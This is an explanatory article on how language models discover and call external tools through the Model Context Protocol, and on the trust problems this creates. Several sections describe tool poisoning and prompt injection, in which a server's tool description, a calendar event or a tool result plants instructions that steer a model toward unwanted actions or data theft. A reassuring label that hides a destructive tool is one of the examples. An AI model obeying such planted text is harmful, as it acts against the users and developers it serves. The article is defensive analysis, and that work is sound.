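# How language models discover and trust external tools: client-server tool protocols and the risk of malicious tool descriptions

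## How language models are connected to outside tools

A large language model takes in text and produces text. On its own, it cannot check today's weather, open a file or send an email, and it has no information beyond its training data. Applications such as ChatGPT, Claude and the assistants in code editors work around these limits by giving the model tools, which are functions that ordinary software runs when the model outputs a request for them.

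In the simplest arrangement, the developer who writes the application also writes its tools. But many tools now come from separate programs, called servers, which other companies or individuals write and often run on their own machines. The main standard for connecting applications to these servers is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. An MCP server supplies its tools and their descriptions, and the application passes the descriptions to the model. The model therefore receives an outsider's text alongside the user's question, and a malicious author can use that text to steer the model. Security researchers call this attack tool poisoning.

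### One tool call, step by step

OpenAI wrote in *ChatGPT plugins*, its announcement of an early tool system, that "the only thing language models can do out-of-the-box is emit text", so some other process has to act on that text. The following example, a weather lookup, uses the steps in *Function calling*, OpenAI's current guide for developers.

1. The user types a question: what is the weather in Paris? The application sends the question to the model along with a list of tools. One of them is `get_weather`, which takes a location as its argument.
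2. The model produces a structured request instead of an answer. It consists of the name `get_weather`, the location "Paris" and an identifier for this particular call, usually in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data.
3. The application reads the request, finds the function with that name and runs it. This is ordinary code, and it may contact a weather service over the internet.
4. The application adds the result to the conversation as text (a temperature of 25, unit C) and labels it with the identifier of the call. Then it sends the model everything so far: the tool definitions, the question, the model's own request and the result.
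5. The model produces an answer for the user, that it is 25°C in Paris today. Or it produces another request, and the loop goes round again.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the same division of labour, except that Anthropic's servers, rather than the developer's code, run the operation for some tools. In both cases the model only requests the operation, and separate software carries it out. That software can also refuse the request or ask the user to approve it first.

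Models learn to write such requests through training. When OpenAI introduced function calling, it had fine-tuned two models (trained them further on a narrower task) to detect when the user's words called for a function and to write JSON that fitted it (*Function calling and other API updates*, 2023). Developers can require a call, force a particular function or rule out calls altogether. By default, the model may make no call, one call or several, and its choice of tool and arguments depends on everything in its input, including the tool descriptions.

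### From plugins to a shared protocol

OpenAI brought out two designs in 2023, and they differed in who wrote the description of a tool.

ChatGPT plugins came first, early in the year. Twelve companies, including Expedia, Instacart and Wolfram, built the first ones, and users chose which plugins to turn on when they started a conversation. Each third-party plugin came with a manifest, a short file that ChatGPT used to learn what the plugin was for and where to find it. OpenAI published an example manifest for a to-do list, which already had separate descriptions for people and for the model. The one for people was "Manages your TODOs!" and the one for the model was "An app for managing a user's TODOs".

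Those two lines are harmless and nearly identical, but they are separate, so the format let an author give the model text that users would not see. On OpenAI's developer forum, a user in the thread *Where is the compact description of your plugin sourced from?* quoted the plugin documentation as saying that OpenAI would insert a compact description of the plugin in a message "invisible to end users". The quotation is second-hand, though it fits the manifest. Tool use thus included third-party text written for the model and hidden from users well over a year before MCP existed.

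Function calling followed on June 13, 2023. The developer of an application described the functions and wrote the code behind them, so the descriptions normally came from the same party as the application rather than from an outside author. But anyone who wanted to connect a model to Slack, for example, had to write and maintain the connection.

In *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, Anthropic complained that every new data source needed its own custom implementation, and it presented the Model Context Protocol (MCP) as the remedy. With a common protocol, an outside developer can write one Slack server that works with every application that supports the protocol, whichever company made the model. According to its *Specification*, MCP takes some inspiration from the Language Server Protocol, an older standard that lets a single program support a programming language in many code editors.

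David Soria Parra pitched the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to a colleague, Justin Spahr-Summers, in the summer of 2024, and the two spent the next few months building it. Anthropic released it as open source on November 25, according to the second-anniversary post by Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), *Two Years of MCP Builders*. At launch, Anthropic's desktop application supported only local servers, which are programs that run on the user's own computer. The March 2025 revision added remote servers and a way to authorize access to them. A remote server's code and tool descriptions are stored on someone else's computer.

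Control of the standard has moved away from Anthropic since then. The maintainers set up formal governance in July 2025 so that anyone could propose changes. In December 2025 Anthropic contributed MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body under the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports many open-source projects. Block and OpenAI contributed the other two founding projects. In its launch announcement, the Agentic AI Foundation (2025) listed Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot, Cursor and VS Code among the products that had adopted MCP, and counted more than 10,000 published servers. OpenAI has retired its original plugins, and the plugins it now accepts from developers provide their tools through MCP.

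The best current measure of adoption is downloads of the software development kits, the code libraries programmers use to build MCP clients and servers. Soria Parra and Delimarsky report more than 700 million downloads in the 30 days to November 23, 2026, up from more than 90 million in November 2025. These figures don't show how many people use the kits, because automated build systems can download the same library many times a day. Actual use has also grown. Tool calls through OpenAI in August 2026 had reached 98 times their January level, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026).

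### Host, client and server

MCP splits the work in the weather example among three parts, whose roles Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* describes. The **host** is the application the user runs, such as a chat program or a code editor. It holds the conversation, calls the model and controls which servers it connects to. The **client** is a component inside the host that talks to exactly one server, so a host connected to five servers runs five clients. The **server** is the local program or remote service that offers the tools.

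If `get_weather` comes from an MCP server, the model produces the same request and the host still picks it up. But in step 3, the host passes the request to the client for the weather server. The client sends it to the server, which looks up the weather. The result returns by the same route, and the host adds it to the model's input.

The model usually runs outside the host, client and server, on its provider's computers, and the host reaches it over the internet. A host can also run a smaller model locally. Credentials are kept in several places. The host handles the user's authorization decisions, and its clients store the credentials for remote servers. The July 2026 revision tightened the rules for these credentials. Under Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, a client must file each one under the login service that issued it and never reuse it with another. A server may also have its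 own secrets. If the weather server buys its forecasts from a commercial provider, it needs that provider's access key. The model doesn't need any of these credentials to write a request for the weather in Paris.

One of the protocol's stated principles is that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers. A weather server, for example, receives the word "Paris" but cannot see the emails the user discussed earlier, unless the model copies something from them into the arguments of a call. This isolation limits what a server can read but does much less to restrict the text it can send to the model, because the host combines text from all its servers into a single model's input.

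An MCP server can offer three kinds of thing:

- **Tools** are functions for the model to call, like the weather lookup.
- **Resources** are data for the user or the model to read. A weather server might offer a list of its measuring stations.
- **Prompt templates**, which the specification simply calls prompts, are ready-made messages that a user can select, for example a request to plan a week's outdoor work around the forecast.

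Extensions to the protocol are adding to what servers can supply. Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (November 24, 2026) announced a public beta in which servers can also supply skills. Skills go further than tool descriptions, which describe what a server can do, by giving the model written guidance on how to carry out longer pieces of work. Claude loads a skill only when it needs it, and the skill changes whenever the server's operator updates it.

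The July 28, 2026 revision of MCP made the protocol stateless, its biggest technical change so far. Under the previous version, a client had to complete an opening exchange, called a handshake, before it could call a tool on a remote server. The server could then issue a session identifier, which every later request had to carry and which tied the client to one running copy of the server. The revision removed both the handshake and the session. Each request now carries the protocol version, the client's identity and a list of what the client supports, so any copy of the server can answer it (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Operators of busy servers had asked for this change because it lets them spread traffic over many machines.

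Only the protocol is stateless. The host still keeps the conversation, and a server can keep information between calls if it issues an explicit identifier for it. In an example from the project's release-candidate post (Model Context Protocol, 2026), one tool creates a shopping basket and returns an identifier, which the model includes in its next call. Information that the software used to pass along behind the scenes now goes through the model's input. The revision also prevents a server from asking the user a question, such as whether to delete three files, unless it is handling a request from the client.

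### Prompt injection

Suppose the weather service returns the temperature in Paris, followed by a request to recommend a particular umbrella shop. Neither the user nor the developer asked for shopping advice. If the model recommends the shop anyway, the request is a prompt injection, meaning text from someone other than the user or developer that a model follows as if it were an instruction.

A program can send a database its command and the customer's data separately, and the database will then never run the data as a command. Language models have no equivalent defence. They receive the host's instructions, the user's question, the tool descriptions and tool results such as a weather report as one long sequence of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. Hosts mark where each part begins, and developers train models to give some parts more authority than others. But the marks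 are also tokens, which the model processes in the same way as the rest, and training only makes the model tend to treat a weather report as information rather than instructions. No separate component checks where each sentence came from and blocks instructions from sources that lack the authority to give them.

A blanket rule against following outside text would also be of little use, because people often want a model to follow it. A user may ask it to install a program using the instructions in a downloaded file. Tool definitions are an even harder case, because their purpose is to guide the model, and a model that ignored all the guidance in them would use its tools badly. OpenAI tells developers that a function's description should explain when and how to use the function. It inserts the definitions into the system message, the part of the input that normally carries the developer's own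 instructions.

Before OpenAI released plugins, its red teamers (testers who act as attackers) found that plugins without safeguards could carry out sophisticated prompt injection and send fraudulent emails. When it launched function calling in June 2023, OpenAI pointed to a proof-of-concept exploit in which untrusted data from a tool's output made a model take unintended actions. It advised developers to take information only from trusted tools and to have the user confirm any action with real-world consequences, such as a purchase. This leaves developers to work out which tools deserve trust. User confirmation also happens only at step 3 of the loop, when the application is about to run a request and the model has already read every tool definition in its input.

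## How a host discovers tools and builds the model's input

A server includes tool definitions in its reply to a client. The host converts them from MCP's format into the one the model's provider accepts. The provider's software then converts them into the layout the model learned in training, and they become part of the model's input. The server's author writes most of the text in these definitions, but the host and the provider decide where it appears in the input.

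### First contact with a server

Before the July 2026 revision, a client and server used a handshake to agree on a protocol version and exchange lists of the features they supported. The revision removed the handshake and added an optional call, `server/discover`, for clients that want to learn a server's capabilities in advance (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Other clients can ask for the tools straight away. If the server doesn't support the version named in the request, it returns an error listing the versions it does support. The client should then try again with a version both support, or show the user an error if there isn't one (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

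Every server must answer `server/discover`, but clients don't have to call it. According to Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* (2026), the reply lists the protocol versions the server supports and the general types of features it offers, such as tools or resources. The client requests the tool definitions separately. The call also helps a client that supports both old and new servers find out which kind is running on the user's computer.

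Two other parts of the reply matter for security. One is the name and version of the server's software, which the server supplies and the protocol does not verify. A server with no connection to Slack could give its name as "Slack", so clients should not base security decisions on this field. The other is `instructions`, optional guidance for the model on how to use the server. The documentation for the Model Context Protocol project's C# library suggests that a client might include this text in a system prompt, where the developer's own instructions normally go. A server can therefore supply text for the model before the host has loaded any of its tools.

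### The tools/list exchange

To get the definitions, the client sends a `tools/list` request. For a small weather server, it could look like this:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/list",
  "id": 7,
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "params": {
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {},
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "version": "3.1", "name": "desk-assistant"
      },
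      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28"
    }
  }
}
```

The `_meta` block holds the details that the handshake used to cover. The server replies with its list, which here has a single tool:

```json
{
  "id": 7,
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "cacheScope": "public",
    "ttlMs": 600000,
    "tools": [{
      "name": "get_weather",
      "title": "Weather now",
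      "description": "Returns the temperature and sky conditions in one city. Use it for current weather, not forecasts.",
      "inputSchema": {
        "type": "object",
        "required": ["location"],
        "properties": {
          "location": {
            "description": "A city, such as Paris",
            "type": "string"
          }
        }
      },
      "outputSchema": {
        "type": "object",
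        "properties": {
          "celsius": { "type": "number" },
          "sky": { "type": "string" }
        }
      },
      "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": true }
    }]
  }
}
```

The lines `ttlMs` and `cacheScope` govern how long the client may keep a copy of the list and who may share it. The rest is the tool definition, whose fields Model Context Protocol's *Tools* sets out:

- `name` identifies the tool in calls. It should have at most 128 characters and use only unaccented letters, digits, underscores, hyphens and dots. It should be unique within its server, but another server may use the same name.
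- `title` is an optional name for the application to display to people.
- `description` explains in ordinary language what the tool does. The page recommends a maximum length for names but none for descriptions.
- `inputSchema` lists the arguments, their types and which of them a call must include. It follows JSON Schema, a standard for describing the structure of JSON data. Each argument can have its own description, so this field can contain prose too.
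- `outputSchema` is an optional description of the result's structure. A server that provides one must return results that fit it, and the client should check that they do.
- `annotations` are optional labels for the tool's behaviour. With `readOnlyHint`, the server labels this tool as one that changes nothing. Clients must treat such labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

Models are the main readers of a tool's description, although MCP calls it "human-readable". Microsoft explains in its advice on using its documentation server that agents (models that carry out tasks by calling tools) use the descriptions to decide which tool to call and with what parameters.

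A server can return different lists to different users, for example by leaving out a tool for sending email when the user has only granted permission to read it. The July revision stopped servers from varying the list between connections, according to the Model Context Protocol's list of changes. Definitions may still differ between users with different permissions, so inspecting one user's list doesn't necessarily cover another's.

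The *Tools* page requires a client to discard a tool definition in one case. Some definitions mark an argument to be copied into the header of a web request, where network equipment can read it, and a client on a remote connection must drop the tool if that marking is malformed. The page has no comparable rule about what instructions for the model a description may contain.

### Where providers place the definitions

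The host now has the definition of `get_weather` and the user's question. Its next step depends on which company provides the model.

For Claude, the host sends Anthropic a list of tools with the conversation. Anthropic's *Define tools* lists each tool's main fields as a name, a description, an input schema and, optionally, sample inputs. These don't include MCP's title, icons or annotations, so a host would normally keep those for its own interface and decisions. The user might then see "Weather now" on an approval screen while the model reads the full description. The 2023 plugin manifest also allowed separate text for people and for the model.

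The host may also have to rename a tool. MCP allows dots in tool names, but Anthropic accepts only letters, digits, underscores and hyphens, so the host must rename a tool called `admin.tools.list` before Claude can use it. When tools come from several places, both Anthropic and MCP recommend prefixes that identify the service or server.

Anthropic's software then builds a system prompt from a template, which the company publishes in outline. The prompt starts with a statement that the model has access to tools, followed by instructions on how to format a call. Next are the tool definitions in JSON Schema format, the system prompt that the host's developer wrote, and the settings for tool use. A server author's tool description therefore appears before the developer's instructions in the same prompt.

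A tool description may be long. Anthropic calls detailed descriptions "by far the most important factor in tool performance" and recommends at least three or four sentences for each tool, covering when to use it and when not to. An honest server author has good reason to write a paragraph of guidance for the model, so length and an instructive tone don't distinguish a malicious description from a good one.

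OpenAI's *Harmony Response Format* (2025) gives the complete input layout for its gpt-oss models, which people can download and run on their own machines. Anyone who writes software to run these models needs to know the layout exactly. The format divides the input into messages, each with a role. The system message contains basic facts such as the date, along with any built-in tools for browsing and running Python code. The developer message contains the application's instructions and, under a separate heading, the functions that the application provides. An MCP host would put its servers' tools under that heading.

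The format also rewrites each definition in a notation based on the programming language TypeScript. The weather tool would come out roughly like this:

```
// Returns the temperature and sky conditions in one city.
// Use it for current weather, not forecasts.
type get_weather = (_: {
// A city, such as Paris
location: string,
}) => any;
```

The description has become a comment. A computer ignores comments when it runs an ordinary program, but a language model reads them along with the rest of the text. The output schema is missing because the format uses `any` as the result type for every function.

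OpenAI documents less about the models it runs itself. Its function-calling guide says that tool definitions go in the system message but doesn't show the full layout. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that OpenAI also tries to keep details such as internal token formats out of its public rules for model behaviour, because those details may change while the intended behaviour stays the same.

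### How much authority a definition has

The position of text in the input matters because providers train models to give some messages priority over others. When messages conflict in the gpt-oss format, models are meant to prioritize system messages, then developer, user, assistant and tool messages. Tool messages contain the results of calls, while the tool's definition is in the developer message, which outranks the user's.

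OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives the fullest published rules for how a model should treat an instruction, such as one inside a tool definition. It ranks instructions by source, with OpenAI's own rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. An instruction in plain, unquoted text normally takes the rank of the message that contains it. Quoted text, data in formats such as JSON or XML, and tool results have no authority by default, so the model should treat instructions found there as information unless someone with authority has asked it to follow them.

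The Model Spec mentions that a system or developer message will list the available tools with some documentation for each. It does not specify how much authority that documentation has, and its general rules support two readings:

- **By position.** The description is ordinary text in the developer message, so it has the developer's authority. An instruction written by the weather server's author would then override a conflicting one from the user.
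- **By origin.** The developer only passed the description along. The Model Spec asks models to look out for untrusted text that nobody has marked as such, and to treat it as though it were in quotation marks. A description would then inform the model without giving it orders.

The format doesn't settle whether a tool description has authority either. The Model Spec lists JSON among the formats without authority, but the gpt-oss layout turns JSON definitions into TypeScript-like code, which isn't on the list. Judging a description by its origin fits the purpose of the rules better, since the server's author is neither the developer nor the user. Applied strictly, though, this reading would stop the model from following even a harmless line such as "use it for current weather, not forecasts". A workable rule would let a description guide the use of its own tool and nothing else, but the Model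 Spec doesn't include such a rule. It does recommend that developers give the model enough information about each tool to judge how far to trust it.

These rules date from the October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe revisions in December 2025 and August 2026 but mention no change to the rules on authority or untrusted text.

Anthropic leaves a similar gap. Its summary of the constitution it wrote for Claude names three "principals", the parties whose wishes Claude should weigh: Anthropic itself, the operators who build applications on its models, and the users. Tool server developers are not among them. Yet the prompt template combines their text with the operator's instructions, and the tool documentation does not rank the two.

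Even a complete set of rules would describe only the behaviour a company is aiming for. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, partly because no training process can cover every situation.

### One question, three servers

Suppose a user has connected three servers to a desktop assistant: a weather server with 3 tools, an email server with 12 and a project tracker with 35. The user asks, "What's the weather in Paris?"

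Anthropic's *Scale to many tools with tool search* puts 50 tools at 10,000 to 20,000 tokens, or 200 to 400 tokens per tool. The table applies that range to the three servers and follows the order of Anthropic's template. The other figures are illustrative round numbers. This host copies each server's `instructions` into its system prompt.

| Part of the input | Who wrote it | Estimated tokens |
|---|---|---|
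| Introduction and rules for formatting calls | Anthropic | 300 |
| 3 weather tools | Weather server's author | 600–1,200 |
| 12 email tools | Email server's author | 2,400–4,800 |
| 35 project tools | Tracker server's author | 7,000–14,000 |
| The host's system prompt | Host's developer | 1,000 |
| `instructions` from the servers | The three server authors | 150 |
| The question | User | 10 |
| **Total** | | **11,460–21,460** |

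The three server authors wrote about 90 percent of this input, and the user wrote ten tokens of it. The servers' share depends heavily on the host, and would drop to between a half and two-thirds if the system prompt ran to 10,000 tokens. In either case, the model reads all 47 email and project definitions to answer a question about the weather.

The model processes the tool descriptions more than once because the host resends the entire input along with the weather server's result. Providers avoid some of this repeated work through prompt caching, which reuses earlier processing of the start of the input if it hasn't changed. Partly for this reason, servers should list their tools in a consistent order under MCP, since a reordered list would count as new text.

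The template doesn't include the author of each tool definition. The model can distinguish where one definition ends and the next begins, but unless the host adds prefixes or groups the tools by server, only their wording suggests which ones came from the same server.

### Loading definitions on demand

Fifty tools are manageable, but some hosts have access to thousands. In its advice for client developers, the Model Context Protocol project compares a host that uses about 150,000 tokens for tool definitions with one that uses about 2,000 by loading only the definitions the task needs. The project calls the second approach progressive discovery. It is also called deferred loading or tool search, and both OpenAI and Anthropic offer it as a built-in feature.

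In the version that the project describes in most detail, a request to email someone the weather would go like this:

1. The host fetches every definition through `tools/list` as usual, but keeps them out of the model's input. The model gets a tool called `search_tools` instead.
2. The model searches for something like "send email". The host returns the names of matching tools, each with a one-line description.
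3. The model picks a candidate and asks for its details. The host returns the full definition.
4. The model calls the tool.

The advice is to switch to this method when definitions reach a set share of the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can read at once, with a suggested threshold between 1 and 5 percent. For a model with a 200,000-token window, 5 percent is 10,000 tokens, which the three servers in the example would already reach. In Anthropic's kit for building agents, the `auto:5` setting turns on tool search at that level.

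The simplest way for a host to search for tools is to match keywords. The host can also compare numerical representations of meaning, so that a search for "message" can find a tool described only as sending email. Another option is to have a second, usually smaller, model choose the tools. According to the project, this works very well but can cost more. It also means that another model reads the server authors' text.

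When a host loads every tool definition, the choice of servers determines which definitions the model reads. With tool search, this also depends on the model's query, the search method and the wording of the definitions. Anthropic tells developers that its search compares queries with tool names and descriptions, and that a descriptive name such as `search_slack_messages` will match more requests. This is sensible advice for honest authors, but because the search uses wording that each server's author controls, any author has some influence over how often the model reads their text.

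A company can place a gateway between the host and the servers to control which tools the host sees. MuleSoft, which makes software for connecting business systems, offers one that intercepts the client's `tools/list` request. The gateway fetches the real list from the server but returns only two tools, one for searching and one for calling whatever the search finds, so the host sees what looks like a server with very few tools. The gateway's operator can choose tools that always appear in full and limit the number of search results.

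The method can extend to entire servers. The MCP project suggests that a host could keep a directory of available servers with short descriptions and connect to a server only when the model determines that it is needed. The model would then help choose which outsiders supply text to its input.

Tool search has a security benefit, because a malicious definition can't influence the model unless a search returns it. But it also makes the model's input harder to inspect beforehand, because a reviewer can tell from the list of connected servers which definitions the model could read, but not which ones it will read in a given conversation.

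Deferred loading can also change where a definition appears in the input. In the four steps above, the full definition reaches the model as the result of a tool call. The Model Spec gives tool results no authority by default, whereas a definition loaded at the start may have the developer's authority. The same sentence from a server could therefore have different authority depending on when the host loaded it. The MCP project's advice on this choice is mainly about cost. It recommends either adding new definitions after the cached part of the prompt or making every call through one general-purpose tool, so that the list never changes.

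### Writing code instead of calling tools

The same guidance describes programmatic tool calling, or code mode, which makes a larger change to what the model reads. The host turns each tool into a function that a program can call. The model writes a short script, the host runs it in a sandbox (an isolated environment with no direct network access), and only the script's final output returns to the model.

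One example task is to find all the errors in the past hour's logs and file a ticket for each distinct one. Ordinary tool calls would pass thousands of log entries through the model's input, whereas in code mode the script filters them in the sandbox and the model receives a one-line summary. Here the host can use the output schema, which the gpt-oss layout discards, to determine each function's return type.

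The functions in the project's example have names and types but no descriptions. A host that generated functions this way would show the model much less text written by the server's authors, although they would still choose the names. The model would also have less guidance on when to use each function, unless the host included the descriptions as comments. The project suggests combining code mode with tool search, in which case the model would read short descriptions while choosing tools.

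### Websites that announce their own servers

In all these designs, someone has already given the host a server's address or a directory of servers to choose from. An Internet-Draft at the IETF, which develops many of the internet's technical standards, proposes a way for agents to find servers themselves. A website would publish a file about its MCP server at a fixed address, `/.well-known/mcp-server`, or announce the server in the domain name system, the internet's directory of site names. An agent visiting an online shop could then discover the shop's server even if the user had never heard of it.

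In an ordinary MCP host, a person usually adds each server, so they have at least one chance to consider who runs it. Under the draft, an agent could find a new source of tool definitions just by visiting a website, though the host would still have to decide whether to connect.

Under the proposal, a site can sign its file so that an agent can check that nobody has altered it. The site can also declare a "trust class" and its login requirements before the agent connects. The signature would help against an impostor who tampered with the file, but not against a site that wrote a misleading tool description itself. The site also chooses its own trust class. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit, and most never become standards.

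## Trust boundaries and the meaning of a trusted server

Much of what an MCP host knows about a server comes from the server itself, as if a website could choose its own trust class. MCP's main rule on trust requires clients to distrust certain labels unless they come from a "trusted server". How much protection this gives depends on what makes a server trusted and on who wrote the text, because a server passes on a good deal of text that the server's author never saw.

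### Where text changes hands

A trust boundary is a point where data passes between parties with different levels of trust. An MCP application has four between the user and the outside world.

| Boundary | What crosses it | Who could have written it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User and host | Questions, files and approvals go in. Answers and approval screens come out. | The user, or the author of anything the user pasted in. A server's author may have written part of an approval screen. | The user, for whatever the host displays |
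| Host and model | The model's whole input goes in. Answers and requests for tool calls come out. | The host's developer, the user, the server authors and anyone whose text a tool returned. The model writes the requests. | The host, before it sends the input and again before it runs a call |
| Client and server | Arguments and credentials go out. Tool definitions, `instructions` and results come back. | The model writes most arguments. Whoever controls the server at that moment decides what comes back. | The server, for arguments. The client, for the format of what comes back. The host or user can also read it. |
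| Server and outside data | Queries go out. Web pages, emails, calendar entries and database records come back. | Potentially anyone | The server's operator. The host sees only what the server passes on. |

Users can check only what the host shows them. The Model Context Protocol's tools page recommends that applications make clear which tools the model can use, signal when it uses one, and ask the user for confirmation. A host could follow all of this advice and still show the user only each tool's title.

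The host sends the model prose from many authors, which ordinary code can't evaluate well. The model's tool requests are structured and easier to check, since the host can compare the tool name and arguments with fixed rules. But a request doesn't record what prompted it, so a request to send an email looks the same whether the idea came from the user or from a sentence in a weather tool's description.

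MCP assigns duties to both servers and clients. Servers must validate the arguments they receive, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitize their outputs. Clients should show the user the arguments before sending them, so the user can notice any private data they contain, and should validate results before the model reads them. These client duties cover calls and results but not tool definitions.

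An honest server can deliver a malicious instruction when it passes on content written by someone else. *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (2026), by maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), describes a demonstration in which researchers hid an attack in the description of a Google Calendar event. An MCP calendar server passed the event to the model, which could do damage because it also had a separate tool for running code on the user's computer. The attack didn't require the calendar server to malfunction. A user who trusts such a server is trusting its operator to report the calendar accurately, but the operator doesn't control what other people write in their events.

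### The wording of MCP's rule

In the formal version of the rule, on the tools page of the current specification, clients "MUST consider tool annotations to be untrusted unless they come from trusted servers". Annotations are labels such as `readOnlyHint`, and the sentence doesn't mention the `description` field.

The specification's overview has a broader version, which applies to "descriptions of tool behavior such as annotations". Since annotations are only an example, the natural reading includes the `description` field. But the "should" in this sentence is lowercase, and MCP gives words like "must" and "should" their formal meaning only in capitals, so the broader version is advice that a client can ignore and still conform to the standard. The wording is the same in the November 2025 version of MCP and in the draft overview that the MCP project has published since the July revision.

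The two pages differ in the same way on user consent. The overview says hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", again with a lowercase "must". The tools page uses a capitalized but weaker word, saying there SHOULD always be a person who can refuse a call. The overview also says that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level", and leaves them to the people who build hosts and servers.

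It's also unclear what distrusting a description would involve. A client can ignore an untrusted annotation and use a cautious default instead, but if it drops the description, the model may not know how to use the tool. The host could refuse the tool, warn the user, or pass the description to the model anyway, and neither page specifies which.

Neither page defines "trusted server". According to the Model Context Protocol maintainers, each client decides how much weight to give a server's annotations, based on the information it has about the server. They add that most clients treat every installed server as trusted and make no further distinctions. In such a client, the rule has almost no effect, because somebody installed every server that could send it an annotation. Some vendors similarly assume that connected servers are trusted.

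### Four things "trusted" can mean

Someone who calls a server trusted might mean that they know who operates it, that the operator means well, that the software is sound, or that the tool definition matches the one someone reviewed. A server can meet any of these conditions and fail another.

Protocols are best at checking identity. When a client logs in to a remote server, a login service sends it a code to exchange for access. If the reply includes the login service's identifier, the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol requires the client to check it against the identifier it recorded earlier. The Agentic AI Foundation says such checks make a client less likely to accept an authorization from one setting in another.

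Suppose an attacker takes over the weather company's account with its hosting provider and rewrites the description of `get_weather`. The web address and the login service still belong to the company, so every identity check succeeds, and the company still means well. But the model is reading a definition that the company didn't write and nobody reviewed.

A server written with good intentions can still be unsafe. A volunteer might write a server to read files in one project folder and forget to reject file paths that lead outside it. The model could then open the user's private documents, even though the author described the tool in good faith. Conversely, a shopping server with no bugs could send each customer's searches to a data broker because its operator built it to do so, and an audit for programming errors would not catch this.

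A reviewed definition can also stop matching the software behind it. The security company Trail of Bits offers a wrapper that records a server's configuration on first use and requires manual approval for updates. If the operator of a remote weather server changed only its code, so that `get_weather` began recording every location, a comparison with the approved definition would find no difference, and a publisher's signature on the definition would still be valid.

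A host can rely on a read-only label only if the operator is honest, the label is correct and the code still matches it. Knowing who the operator is also helps, because the host's developer or the user can then consider the operator's record. A company that writes its own servers and runs them behind its own login can come close to meeting all four conditions. A person who installs a stranger's server from the internet may not be able to confirm any of them.

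### Labels that a host cannot check

Annotations are the part of a tool definition for which MCP's designers faced the trust problem most directly. They added them in the March 2025 revision, and the set still has four labels for behaviour, each true or false:

| Annotation | What it means if true | Default | What a host might do if true |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't modify its environment | False | Skip the confirmation screen |
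| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may be destructive, rather than only adding something | True | Show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | False | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with an open set of outside parties | True | Examine the result for untrusted content |

By default, a host should assume that a tool without annotations can change or destroy things, cause trouble if called twice, and bring in outside material. The Model Context Protocol maintainers report that many servers have no annotations and that clients vary in how strictly they apply these defaults.

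Because the defaults are the most cautious settings, an author who changes one is asking the host to be less careful. An honest author does this to spare users needless confirmation screens, but an attacker can also label a tool read-only and have it delete files. A host can safely believe a warning from any server, because the worst outcome is an unnecessary question to the user, but a reassuring label is useful only if the host already has reason to trust the server.

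Justin Spahr-Summers, MCP's co-creator, raised this problem when he reviewed the original proposal. He wrote that the information would be very useful if it could be trusted, but wondered "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable". Another participant, Basil Hosmer, wanted clients to ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the display title. The designers compromised by calling all the labels hints, requiring clients to distrust them by default, and letting each client decide when to make an exception.

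The maintainers have since distinguished a hint, which informs a decision, from a contract, which enforces one. They argue that if a label is valuable only when it is true, its author wants a contract, which belongs in the login system, the network connection or the environment where the tool runs. For example, if a host runs a local tool in a sandbox that blocks writing to the disk, the tool cannot alter the user's files, whatever its label.

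`readOnlyHint` is an awkward case by that test, because its most obvious use is to skip a confirmation screen, which is safe only if the label is true. The maintainers accept that a host can't act on this label when it comes from an untrusted server. They see more promise in using annotations as one input among several, such as in a company rule that blocks tools that contact outside systems once a session has accessed private data.

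In March 2026, clients most commonly used annotations for confirmation screens, but MCP's maintainers knew of no client that displayed the annotations on those screens or let users filter tools by them. The nearest equivalent was a read-only mode in GitHub's server, which about 17 percent of its users had turned on. Developers of autonomous agents tended to consider confirmations a nuisance and rely on sandboxes. Large organizations wanted more annotations than MCP had.

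### Proposals for trust and sensitivity labels

Some of the requests for more labels respond to what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to send information out. An agent with all three is an easy target for data theft. A tool that searches email may be harmless in one session and dangerous in another that also has a tool for posting to the web. Labels on each tool could help a host notice when a session has all three capabilities.

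Employees of GitHub and OpenAI wrote the most relevant proposal, *Trust and Sensitivity Annotations*, in response to gaps they found when running MCP in their products. It would label the results of tool calls as well as the tools themselves. In *SEP-1862*, Sam Morrow of GitHub (SamMorrowDrums, 2025) lists labels for sensitive data, private data, outside material, suspected malicious activity and the source of the content. A search that returned ten emails could label each one separately. The labels would persist through the session, so a host that had shown the model a stranger's email could require the user's approval before the model sent anything out.

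The discussion concerns another of Morrow's proposals, which would let a tool's labels vary from call to call. With fixed labels, a single file-management tool that can both read and delete has to be labelled destructive, so the host asks for confirmation even when the model calls it only to read a file. Under the proposal, a client could send the server the intended arguments and get back a definition labelled for that call. This would reduce needless confirmations, but the client would still depend on the server to label the call accurately. The reply would also contain a complete tool definition, and one reviewer asked what a client should do if its input schema differed from the original.

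None of this has become part of MCP. When the project set up an interest group on annotations in April 2026, its *Tool Annotations Charter* listed both proposals as drafts. The group can make recommendations but not binding decisions. The July revision didn't change the behavioural labels, and neither proposal appears in the project's index of accepted and final proposals, which has entries from as late as October.

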